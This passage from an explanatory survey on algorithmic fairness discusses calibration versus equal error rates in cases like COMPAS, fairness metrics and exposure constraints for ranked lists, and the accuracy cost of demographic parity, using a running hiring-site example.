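f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75)

For a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in Broward County were 12 points apart, so scores that met all three conditions to within 1% would have had to average almost 0.9 for the people who were arrested again. No one has predicted rearrest nearly that well with COMPAS. But for a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for groups like these. It leaves open whether such scores exist, and later researchers took up that question.

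### Keeping calibration and one other equality

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration and required only one kind of error to be equal across groups. On the hiring site, relevant candidates have an average score of 0.68 in A and 0.66 in B. If the site wants these averages to be equal but can't improve its predictions for B, it has to make its predictions for A worse.

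In this method, the site picks 13% of the candidates from A at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of 0.5. The scores stay calibrated because half of the people picked are relevant. The average score for relevant candidates in A falls to 0.66, which closes the gap with B. But the average for irrelevant candidates in A rises from 0.32 to 0.34 while B's stays at 0.15, so that gap widens.

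Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can meet the same condition with fewer errors if the worse-off group's predictions can't be improved. They have reservations about the result because it helps nobody in B, and a strong candidate from A can lose a high score at random. They expect most practitioners to object to this in medicine or criminal justice.

Sometimes even the lottery can't make the groups equal. To equalize the average scores of irrelevant candidates, the site would have to raise B's average from 0.15 to 0.32. But the least informative calibrated scores give everyone in B 0.30, so the average can't go higher than that. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. In their heart disease test, they equalized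 a weighted combination of the two kinds of error instead. The groups started out nearly equal, and the adjustment made the predictions only slightly worse.

### Calibrated scores, equal decisions

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion about COMPAS. They require the scores to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for decisions made by applying a single cut-off to those scores. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't apply because the average scores of positives and of negatives may differ between groups.

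The hiring site can do this. It leaves A's list alone and lets 80 more irrelevant candidates from B onto the shortlist, so that B's list has 240 relevant people and 140 irrelevant ones. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The site then assigns these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people on the shortlist | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Score of people passed over | 0.20 | 0.10 |

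Each score equals the share of people with that score who are relevant, so the scores are calibrated. An employer who interviews everyone scoring above 0.5, whatever their group, will pick exactly this shortlist.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that calibrated scores can produce a given set of decisions with equal error rates if, in every group, the share of relevant people is at least the cut-off among those selected and below it among those passed over. Better data make this condition easier to meet. Their method, applied to COMPAS with a cut-off of 0.54, removed the difference in error rates between the races and kept the scores calibrated.

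Precision is what gives way. A shortlisted candidate from B is now relevant 63% of the time and one from A 80% of the time, so the site has lost the property that Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS. The scheme also depends on knowing the employer's cut-off. One who interviews only people above 0.7 would see nobody from B at all, although a sharper set of scores would have put 240 relevant people from B at 0.8. (Reich and Vijaykumar can design scores for a range of cut-offs, at some cost in accuracy.)

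Their lending example suggests that approving reliable payers at equal rates across groups can add little to the lender's loss. Using American survey data, they predicted whether people would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, and compared people who had gone beyond secondary school with people who hadn't. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of the reliable payers in the more educated group and 66.1% in the other. Their method approved 72.7% in both, and the lender's loss, on the paper's scale, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving out the sensitive features was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

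In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker form of calibration called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and it can hold alongside equalized odds even when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect.

### Nearly equal

Few organizations need rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that a gap of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They add a tolerance to each rate in equations like Chouldechova's and map which combinations of error rates remain possible. This requires only the two base rates and the tolerances, so a company can check which combinations are possible before it trains a model.

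With a somewhat better model, the hiring site could keep the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision within a tolerance of five points, even though the base rates are 20 points apart. Suppose it shortlisted 395 relevant and 70 irrelevant people from A, and 252 relevant and 63 irrelevant people from B. The true positive rates would be 79% for A and 84% for B, the false positive rates 14% and 9%, and precision 85% and 80%.

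A real model may not achieve a combination that the arithmetic permits, so Bell and colleagues also ran experiments on five real data sets. They found many models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and precision were all nearly equal across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. Near-equality was easier to achieve when the organization could select only a few people, for example because it had few loans or interviews to give.

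That last finding deserves some suspicion, because when rates are small, the ratio between them matters as well as the difference. Suppose the hiring site kept only a random 40% of its original shortlist. In both groups, the true positive rate would be 32% and precision would be 80%. The false positive rates would be 8% for A and 3.4% for B, which are within five points of each other. The site would now be fair by this standard, but irrelevant people from A would still be more than twice as likely to be shortlisted as those from B, and the site would pass over most of the relevant candidates.

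Still, Bell and colleagues make a good case for trying despite the theorems, which rule out only exact equality. How close a particular site can get depends on its base rates, its data and the length of its list.

### Coins and rooms

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness, some of which conflict. If fairness requires all of them, almost every prediction is unfair to someone. Some philosophers conclude instead that several of these criteria are not requirements of fairness.

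Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for this with an imaginary case. Everyone receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which differs from coin to coin. People then go at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on each person's coin as their score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the method ignores which room a person is in.

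Suppose the coins fall as follows, and land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

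Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this method violates all but one of them, calibration. The violations arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain them, since the base rates are equal. Because the method is plainly fair, Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a paper in which Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a hiring site bases its prediction about a candidate on records of other, similar people. A criterion might therefore be unnecessary for the first kind of prediction but necessary for the second.

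Hedden anticipates part of this. He imagines replacing the coins with loans or reoffending, using any well-calibrated method of prediction, and assigning people to the rooms at random. The same violations can occur, and it still seems wrong to call the method unfair to anyone because of their room. But the example relies on rooms that have no history and don't affect the lives of the people in them. Hedden grants that race and gender differ in both respects.

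Group size also matters. A lopsided mix of coins isn't surprising in a room of 20 people, but if thousands of people went into two rooms at random, the mixes would be almost identical, and so would the error rates. When large social groups show gaps like those in the table, chance is a poor explanation, and it makes sense to look for a cause. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but he accepts that they can be some evidence of unfairness, so his argument doesn't give a site's owner a reason to ignore them.

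He also distinguishes between a prediction and what people do with it. If accurate scores lead to unjust results, the best remedy may be to change the decision or the social conditions behind it. Narayanan (2025) is more sceptical, and argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error* that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

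### Should false positive rates be equal?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against requiring equal false positive rates, the criterion at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organizer doesn't know anyone's height but does know the length of their stride, and a given stride means the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman. The organizer turns away everyone whose stride is 160 or more, which wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women (20%) and 40 of the 80 men (50%) who were short enough to go safely. Yet the men seem to have no grounds for complaint. To equalize the rates using stride alone, the organizer would have to turn away some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

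Long argues that any procedure that relies on prediction exposes people to a risk of wrong decisions, and that it is fair if it gives proper weight to the interests of everyone at risk. This requires setting the right threshold. Moving that threshold for one group would give its members' interests more or less weight than other people's. He also considers a version of the COMPAS case in which the county gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require Black defendants to meet a higher threshold to receive the money.

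A false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. If Broward County's police had arrested another 1,600 Black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had rated all of them low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 24%, but the same 805 people would still have been false positives.

Long overstates the mathematics, though, when he writes that with calibrated scores and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The list built by Reich and Vijaykumar's method is a counterexample. Its scores are calibrated, the threshold is 0.5 for both groups, and the false positive rates are equal even though the base rates are 50% and 30%. Error rates depend not only on base rates but also on how well the scores separate people.

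The best reply to Long is that a high false positive rate may mean an organization knows too little about a group to tell its members apart, and the organization can address that without changing anyone's threshold. Pleiss and colleagues recommend this for COMPAS, where they think the most meaningful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants through more data or more informative features. ProPublica's appeal to the defendants' point of view is also persuasive here, because poor predictions harm people who would never have reoffended, and more of that harm falls on one race. Unequal false positive rates are therefore a reason to investigate, which gives them less weight than ProPublica did but more than Long's argument suggests.

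### Is calibration required?

Hedden and Long both keep calibration as a fairness criterion, though Hedden does so more tentatively. The argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence whoever is being scored. Otherwise, as Pleiss and colleagues point out, judges would have an incentive to consider race when interpreting the scores.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the calibration requirement by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. Suppose a manager finds foreign transcripts harder to read, so 80% of the local graduates she calls "promising" do well, but only 70% of the foreign ones do. Her judgments aren't calibrated, but most people wouldn't call her unfairly biased for that reason alone. There seems to be little reason to hold software to a stricter standard. If software doesn't have to be calibrated either, it may be permissible to adjust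 its scores afterwards to reduce a gap in false positive rates.

The comparison is less convincing once the manager knows about the pattern. If she still treats the two kinds of "promising" as equal, she is making a choice that someone could reasonably ask her to defend. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, work through hypothetical decisions and argue that a lack of calibration is discriminatory in some of them but not in others, depending on how people use the prediction.

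Even defenders of calibration rarely think it is enough to make decisions fair. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel calls calibration generally desirable but says it does little to guarantee equitable decisions. He would rather treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available.

Hedden raises a difficult case in which the coins have no labels, and all anyone knows is that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. Hedden would accept this and give up the idea that a fair prediction must ignore group membership. Someone who objects to being judged only by their room could just as reasonably give up calibration instead.

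## What does equal treatment mean in a ranked list?

All six applicants for the software engineering job appear in the employer's results. If appearing counts as being selected, the site selects 100% of the men and 100% of the women, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Its relevance estimates are also perfectly calibrated. None of these criteria depends on the order of the list, so all three are met even though the women get 45% less exposure than the men.

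The site equalized error rates in its shortlist by adding 80 people from group B and leaving group A alone. It can't fix the order of a ranking this way, because the total exposure is fixed. Under the DCG curve, six positions carry 3.30 units of exposure in total, so one applicant can gain exposure only if others lose it. A ranking also has no natural line between a good outcome and a bad one. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, point out that a place in the top five is at least as good as a place in the top ten, which is at least as good as a place in the top twenty.

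Some researchers count how many members of each group appear near the top, while others measure how much attention each group receives. The two approaches can give different results for the same list.

### Counting people near the top

The simplest approach is to pick a cut-off k and compare the share of each group that makes the top k. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) still measures fairness this way. But people stop reading at different points, and a group's share can change with the cut-off. On XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries, women made up 27% of the top 40 results for "economist" in January 2017 but only one of the top ten.

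A stricter approach is to check every *prefix* of the list, meaning the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. In the example from the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, the university that wanted two men and two women among its four interviewees could list the men first. But if it interviews in ranked order and might stop early, it may want balance in every prefix. It would then move the woman with 11 points above the man with 12, so that the sexes alternate.

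Yang and Stoyanovich turned this idea into a measure. They compare a group's share of the top 10, top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, and give the early checkpoints more weight:

rND = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log₂ i) × |group's share of the top i − group's share of the whole list|, for i = 10, 20, 30, …

Z is the largest value the sum could take, so the result runs from 0 (fair) to 1. Sorting the Broward County defendants by COMPAS score gave an rND of 0.44 for race and 0.15 for sex. The result depends a good deal on the choice of formula. For a ranking by number of prior arrests, rND was 0.23 for race, but a related measure that defines distance differently gave 0.04.

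rND's first checkpoint is the top ten, so moving a woman from tenth place to first doesn't change the score. As Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues observe in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2023), rND also can't show which group is disadvantaged, because it uses absolute differences.

### A statistical test for each prefix

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) instead sets a minimum number of women for each prefix of the list, meaning its first k places. The minimum is based on filling each place by tossing a weighted coin that picks a woman with probability p. The list fails if, for any prefix, the probability that the coin would pick as few women as the prefix contains, or fewer, is at or below a threshold α.

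Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Three tosses produce no women 12.5% of the time, so a list may begin with three men. Four tosses produce no women only 6.25% of the time, so the top four must include a woman. Continuing in this way gives the minimum for each prefix:

| Length of prefix | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 9–11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Testing every prefix gives a fairly generated list more chances to fail. A list of 12 filled by fair coin tosses breaks at least one of these minimums about 15% of the time, although α was supposed to limit that to 10%. Zehlike and colleagues calculate how far to lower the threshold for each test. With p = 0.5, it drops to 0.031 for a list of 40 and to 0.0096 for a list of 1,000.

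Their algorithm keeps the women and the men in separate queues, each sorted by score, and fills the list from the top. If the table requires another woman at the next position, it takes the best remaining woman. Otherwise it takes the best remaining person of either sex. Some people therefore end up below, or lose their place to, someone with a lower score. Zehlike and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps the largest score gap between two such people as small as the test allows, provided each group stays in score order. Still, in an experiment that ranked the 1,000 defendants least likely to reoffend, with Black defendants as the protected group, the person with the largest gap fell 319 places.

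The value of p has to come from outside the mathematics, for example from Spain's law requiring that women make up at least 40% of candidates on larger electoral lists.

The six applicants pass this test with p = 0.5. The first three people in the list are men, which the table allows, and the fourth is a woman. So a ranking that gives women 45% less exposure counts as fair. This happens because the method is a significance test, and a short list contains too little evidence to rule out chance.

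A fixed quota avoids that problem. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (2023) sets a minimum and maximum share of the top k places for each group. With a minimum of one half at every k, the top two must include at least one woman and the top four at least two. The ranking could then alternate men and women, starting with a man. But a man would hold the better place in every pair, and the women would still get 25% less exposure.

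### Dividing up the exposure

Singh and Joachims apply their rules to exposure directly. Their simplest rule is demographic parity of exposure, under which the average man and the average woman get the same amount:

Exposure(men) = Exposure(women)

No single order of the six applicants can split the 3.30 units equally, with 1.65 for each group. The group with first place gets 1.00 from that position alone. Even if its other two members come fifth and sixth, they add 0.39 and 0.36, for a total of 1.74. This is the closest a fixed order can come to an equal split, and it leaves the other group with 10% less.

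Longer lists offer more ways to balance the sums. When Singh and Joachims applied the rule to 25 news articles from two sources, the best solution was almost a fixed order except at the very top. But exact equality generally requires more than one ranking, so they let the site draw a ranking at random and define exposure as the average over the draws.

Six applicants can appear in 720 orders and twenty in more than two quintillion, so choosing a probability for each order separately is hopeless. The way around this is to work with the probability Pᵢⱼ that applicant i appears in position j. For twenty applicants there are only 400 of these. If uᵢ is the relevance of applicant i and vⱼ the exposure of position j, then applicant i's expected exposure is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ, and the site's problem is to

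maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

subject to these conditions:

- Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = 1 for every applicant, since everyone must appear somewhere.
- Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = 1 for every position, since each place holds one person.
- Every Pᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1.
- The chosen fairness rule holds.

A table of probabilities in which each row and each column adds up to 1 is called *doubly stochastic*. The goal is to maximize the expected DCG. Everything in the problem is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

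The site still has to turn the table into actual rankings. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann shows that any doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of ordinary rankings. To find these rankings, the site looks for one that puts each applicant in a position where the table gives them a positive probability. It sets the ranking's weight to the smallest of those probabilities, subtracts that weight from each table entry the ranking uses, and repeats until every entry is zero. For n applicants, (n − 1)² + 1 rankings are always enough. The site then draws one ranking at random according to the weights. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search doesn't see the order change.

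For the six applicants, the site alternates men and women and tosses a coin to decide whether a man or a woman comes first. Applicants stay in order of relevance within their own group, and both groups have an average exposure of 0.55. Adding 0.03 to each woman's relevance, sorting, and breaking the ties with the same coin toss gives the same solution.

Singh and Joachims report that this lowers DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. (These totals are higher than the 2.58 given earlier because they correspond to natural logarithms and to relevances from 0.82 down to 0.77.) The loss is small because the applicants are almost equally relevant. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would produce the same coin toss, since it ignores relevance. DCG would then fall from about 2.53 to 1.99, a loss of 21%, and employers would find an unsuitable applicant in every other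 position.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

To avoid that result, Singh and Joachims offer a second rule that takes relevance into account. With U for a group's average relevance, it requires

Exposure(men) / U(men) = Exposure(women) / U(women)

They call this the *disparate treatment* constraint, by analogy with medicine: exposure is the treatment, and a click is its effect. When the site sorts the six applicants by relevance, the men's side of the equation is 1.75 times the women's. The men's average relevance is 4% higher, so under this rule their exposure should be 4% higher too. The site can achieve that by weighting the coin so that a man comes first 57% of the time. On the scale used earlier, the possibilities compare as follows:

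| Ranking | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 2.581 |
| Alternating, man always first | 0.63 | 0.47 | 2.577 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 | 2.571 |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.570 |

A third rule, the *disparate impact* constraint, applies to clicks. Singh and Joachims assume that an employer clicks on a profile if they see it and find it relevant, so an applicant's expected clicks are exposure times relevance. A group's click-through rate, CTR, is the average of these, and the rule requires

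CTR(men) / U(men) = CTR(women) / U(women)

The third rule mostly ignores relevance, although it looks like a stronger commitment to it. Clicks already rise with relevance, so dividing them by relevance mostly cancels it out. If everyone within a group is equally relevant, the third rule is identical to the equal exposure rule. For the six applicants, the fair coin toss satisfies the third rule almost perfectly, so a site that chose this rule to reward relevance would get something very near parity.

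Proportional exposure has a different weakness in that it may be impossible to achieve. Under the DCG curve, the sorted list gives two groups of three the most unequal exposure possible, averaging 0.71 for one group and 0.39 for the other, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. If the men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.02, the rule requires a ratio of about 40 to 1. Sixth place still gets 36% as much exposure as first place, so no order or lottery can produce that ratio, and the linear program has no solution.

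Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, warn that exposure constraints can become impossible to satisfy with more than two groups. This can't be true of equal exposure, because a random shuffle achieves it for any number of groups. Their objection that the constraints are slow to apply to long lists is more persuasive, because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the list's length and splitting the solution into rankings is also slow. They replace the strict constraint with a goal that the system optimizes, which is faster.

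### Taking turns over many searches

Equal exposure for groups can leave large differences between individuals. Under the coin toss, the strongest man gets an average exposure of 0.82 and the third man 0.37, although their relevance is 0.80 and 0.78. The original ranking looked unfair because it turned small differences in relevance into large differences in exposure, and the coin toss does the same within each group.

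Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to individuals. They require the ratio aᵢ/rᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention person i receives and rᵢ is their relevance, to be the same for everyone. A single ranking rarely achieves this, so they add up attention and relevance over a series of searches and require the totals to be proportional. They call this *amortized* fairness. If it holds for individuals, it also holds for groups, because a group's totals are the sums of its members' totals.

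After one search with the sorted list, the strongest man has received 30% of the attention but accounts for 17% of the total relevance. The woman in last place has received 11% and accounts for 16%. At the next search, the method ranks people to minimize the total gap between the attention they have received and the attention they are due. Biega and colleagues also require each ranking's quality, measured by DCG, to stay above a chosen fraction of the best possible.

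They tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as a stand-in for relevance. When they assumed that only the first result gets any attention and always sorted by rating, unfairness grew by the same amount with every search. Without a strict floor on quality, taking turns brought unfairness back almost to zero, but only once every n searches, where n is the number of listings. Boston had 3,944 listings, so a host there might wait through thousands of searches for a turn at the top.

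The method also needs people to appear in rankings often. On data from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, each author appeared in relatively few rankings, so the method took longer to achieve fairness. In a synthetic test where relevance dropped off very steeply, no one could be reordered if rankings had to keep even half of the best possible quality.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) object to adding up attention over different queries. A site could make up for someone's lack of exposure by showing them in the wrong searches, such as showing a neglected programmer to employers who want an accountant. They propose instead that items equally relevant to a given query should have equal expected exposure in the results for that query.

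A fixed ranking can't give equally relevant items equal exposure, since one of them has to come first. The ideal system for Diaz and colleagues instead draws at random from all the best possible rankings. If m items are relevant and the rest are not, each relevant item should get the average exposure of the first m places. They score a system by the squared distance between the exposure it gives and this target, which splits into two parts. The first measures how unevenly the system spreads exposure and the second how much of it goes to relevant items, so a random shuffle does well on the first but badly on the second.

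Under their principle, how much exposure each of the six applicants should get depends on how finely the site grades relevance. If it marks all six as relevant, each should get an exposure of 0.55. If it treats 0.80 and 0.79 as different grades, there is only one best ranking, and the target is the sorted list with its 45% gap. Someone has to decide which differences in relevance are real, just as someone had to decide whether 10 and 8 points were similar scores.

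### Comparing two items at a time

The exposure rules rely on a model of how far people read and on estimates of relevance for everything in the list. *Pairwise* fairness needs neither a browsing model nor a complete set of judgments. It asks how often a ranker puts the better of two items on top, and whether that depends on which groups they come from. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, define the accuracy for pairs in which the better item belongs to group A and the worse one to group B as

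Acc(A > B) = P(ranker places x above x′ | x is better than x′, x in A, x′ in B)

*Pairwise equal opportunity* requires the ranker to be equally likely to place a preferred item above a less preferred one for every combination of groups. If students prefer cheap restaurants, a cheap French restaurant should be as likely to rank above an expensive Mexican one as a cheap Mexican restaurant is to rank above an expensive French one. *Pairwise statistical parity* ignores price and requires each cuisine to rank higher in half of the pairs that contain one restaurant of each.

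Narasimhan and colleagues think the second version is useful when raters can't compare items across groups, for example when the people who rate sports videos know nothing about cooking shows. A third version requires only that the ranker be equally accurate within each group. Pairs also work for traits that don't divide people into groups, such as age. One can check whether the ranker is as accurate when the older candidate is better as when the younger one is.

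A perfect ranker satisfies pairwise equal opportunity, just as a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so the sorted list of six applicants passes. The list fails pairwise parity because men win all nine mixed pairs. But pairwise parity can miss other disparities, because it counts a win at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top. If eight people are ranked in the order two men, four women, two men, each group wins eight mixed pairs, which is perfect parity. Yet the women get 27% less exposure than the men, and anyone who stops after two results sees only men.

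Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, used pairs of items to test a large, live recommender system. For a small share of requests, they picked two relevant items at random, showed them in second and third place in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. This gave them feedback that didn't depend on the system's own choices, and they could then check whether the model would have ranked the clicked item higher.

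Pairwise fairness measures separate comparisons within a group from comparisons between groups, because an overall figure can hide the difference. Suppose two searches each rank the same three items from group A and three from group B. In the first, the user clicks A1, and the ranking is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3. In the second, the user clicks B1, and the ranking is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Both times the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But in the second search it ranks below every item from the other group and above only items from its own, which suggests that the ranker favors group A regardless of what the user wants.

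The live system had this second problem. Beutel and colleagues studied a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of all items. In pairs with one item from the subgroup and one from outside it, the model's accuracy was 35.6% higher when users clicked the outside item. They retrained the model with a penalty for any link between an item's group and how well the model told clicked from unclicked items, and the difference shrank to 2.6%. Accuracy fell for the outside items. When both items in a pair came from the same group, the accuracy gap between the groups hardly changed, going from 14.9% to 16.7%.

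The old model ranked subgroup items above others about as often as users preferred them, so it was already roughly fair by the standard of proportional exposure. The new model ranks subgroup items higher more often than their clicks would justify, so that people who want them can find them. This resembles the COMPAS dispute, where a score could mean the same thing for both groups and still be wrong more often about one of them. Beutel and colleagues also use group-average scores, like the 0.5 and 0.3 described earlier, to prove that calibration doesn't guarantee pairwise fairness.

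### Which lists do people consider fair?

Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven group fairness metrics against thirteen properties that seem desirable, such as showing which group is worse off and staying within fixed limits. Most of the metrics had only a few of these properties, so formal properties alone are unlikely to settle which metric to use.

Another approach is to ask people which rankings they consider fair. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) asked 480 participants to judge how a fictional school district awarded scholarships to eight students. The top-ranked student got $8,000, the next $7,000, and so on down to $1,000. Participants saw each student's grade and group (Black or white for some participants, "purple" or "yellow" for others) and rated the fairness of seven rankings on a six-point scale. The instructions attributed the rankings to a committee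 and didn't mention algorithms.

The researchers built the rankings around two metrics. NDKL is a prefix measure, related to Yang and Stoyanovich's, that gives more weight to the top of the list. Attribute rank parity (ARP) is a pairwise measure that weights all parts of the list equally. Some rankings were fair by one metric and unfair by the other.

Participants mostly wanted the students ranked by grades. One ranking, with four students from each group, put everyone from one group above everyone from the other. It got the worst possible score on both metrics, but it followed the grades, and participants rated it among the fairest. In written comments, many participants objected to any departure from grades. Others accepted that a student's circumstances could matter but wanted the committee to say so openly.

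Participants leaned towards NDKL over the other metric. When the groups were equal in size, NDKL was ahead in 59 of 64 comparisons, though few of those differences were statistically significant. With six students in the higher-graded group and two in the other, it was ahead in 40 comparisons and behind in 22. With the sizes reversed, it was ahead in 36 and behind in 27.

This is weak evidence for prefix measures over pairwise ones. In the six-to-two condition, one of the two rankings representing NDKL was in exact grade order, so participants who chose it may just have preferred ranking by grade. Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute much of the preference to NDKL's rankings staying closer to grade order. Race also affected the answers. When grades varied widely, 92% of participants rated the grade-order ranking positively if the higher-graded group was Black, compared with 70% if it was white.

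The experiment didn't test an exposure rule. Its design would have made that difficult, because each participant judged single lists with fixed prizes, whereas exposure rules usually depend on candidates taking turns in the higher positions. People who dislike seeing a student with a grade of 92 placed above one with 99 might not mind two nearly tied applicants swapping places from one search to the next. Participants judged rankings fairer when the grades were close together, at least when the groups were equal in size.

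## Does making rankings fairer make them less accurate?

Some fairness rules inevitably leave an employer with fewer good candidates on a shortlist, while others have almost no effect on its quality or even improve it. Much depends on whether the records used to score candidates are accurate.

### The least error that parity allows

Suppose the records are right, and 50% of the candidates in group A and 30% of those in group B are relevant. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a site shortlists the same share of both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the gap in base rates:

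Error(A) + Error(B) ≥ |p(A) − p(B)|

An error here is either a relevant person passed over or an irrelevant person shortlisted. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each error moves the number of people shortlisted at most one away from the number who are relevant. A group's selection rate therefore can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate.
2. Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate s. The error rate is then at least |0.5 − s| in A and at least |0.3 − s| in B.
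3. Whatever s is, those two distances add up to at least 0.2, the distance between 0.5 and 0.3.

A site with perfect information can reach this floor with any selection rate from 30% to 50%. At 40%, it misjudges 10% of each group. At 50%, it misjudges no one in A and 20% of B. If only one candidate in ten belonged to B, a 50% selection rate would produce an overall error rate of just 2%, which would hide the 20% error rate for B.

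When selection rates are only approximately equal, the difference between them is subtracted from the minimum sum of the two error rates. If the site selects 50% of A and 40% of B, the error rates must add up to at least 0.1.

Equalized odds and calibration don't impose a minimum loss of accuracy, because a perfect predictor satisfies both whatever the base rates are. A perfect predictor also satisfies equal overall error rates, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses as an alternative to parity. An imperfect site may still lose accuracy by meeting equalized odds, as the hiring site did when it added 80 irrelevant people from B to its shortlist. But that loss disappears as predictions improve, unlike the minimum loss under parity.

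### What parity costs an imperfect site

Real models usually make more errors than the floor requires, so the floor alone doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose under parity. The hiring site's original shortlist misclassified 20% of A and 12% of B, so its error rates added up to 0.32. To shortlist 40% of each group, the site would have to drop 100 people from A, about 80 of them relevant, and add 100 people from B, about nine of them relevant. The number of relevant people on the shortlist would fall from 640 to 569, and the two error rates would add up to 0.46.

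The number of relevant people lost is the number of people swapped times the difference in their chances of being relevant, which is 100 × (0.8 − 0.086), or about 71. If each of the next 100 candidates from B had a 75% chance of being relevant, the same change would lose only five.

Zhao and Gordon measured the loss in accuracy with data from the 1994 US census, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features. Training penalized the first network whenever the second predicted sex well, which pushed the first to discard information about sex.

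| Weight of the penalty | Gap in selection rates | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 0.275 |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 0.286 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 0.295 |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 0.360 |

Removing most of the gap raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Removing another 0.4 points of the gap raised the error by 3.5 points. Predicting a low income for everybody would satisfy parity perfectly and be wrong about 24.6% of the time. The heaviest penalty therefore halved the network's accuracy advantage over that baseline. The difference between men's and women's error rates stayed at around 11 points throughout.

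### Two beliefs about a measured gap

All these figures depend on the records being correct. Suppose 500 of B's 1,000 candidates are good, but the site has recorded 200 of them as irrelevant because prejudiced employers ignored them. A perfect shortlist would take 500 people from each group. It would satisfy parity and contain no mistakes, but checking it against the records would show an error rate of 20% in B, exactly what the floor requires. The apparent loss of accuracy would come entirely from the bad records.

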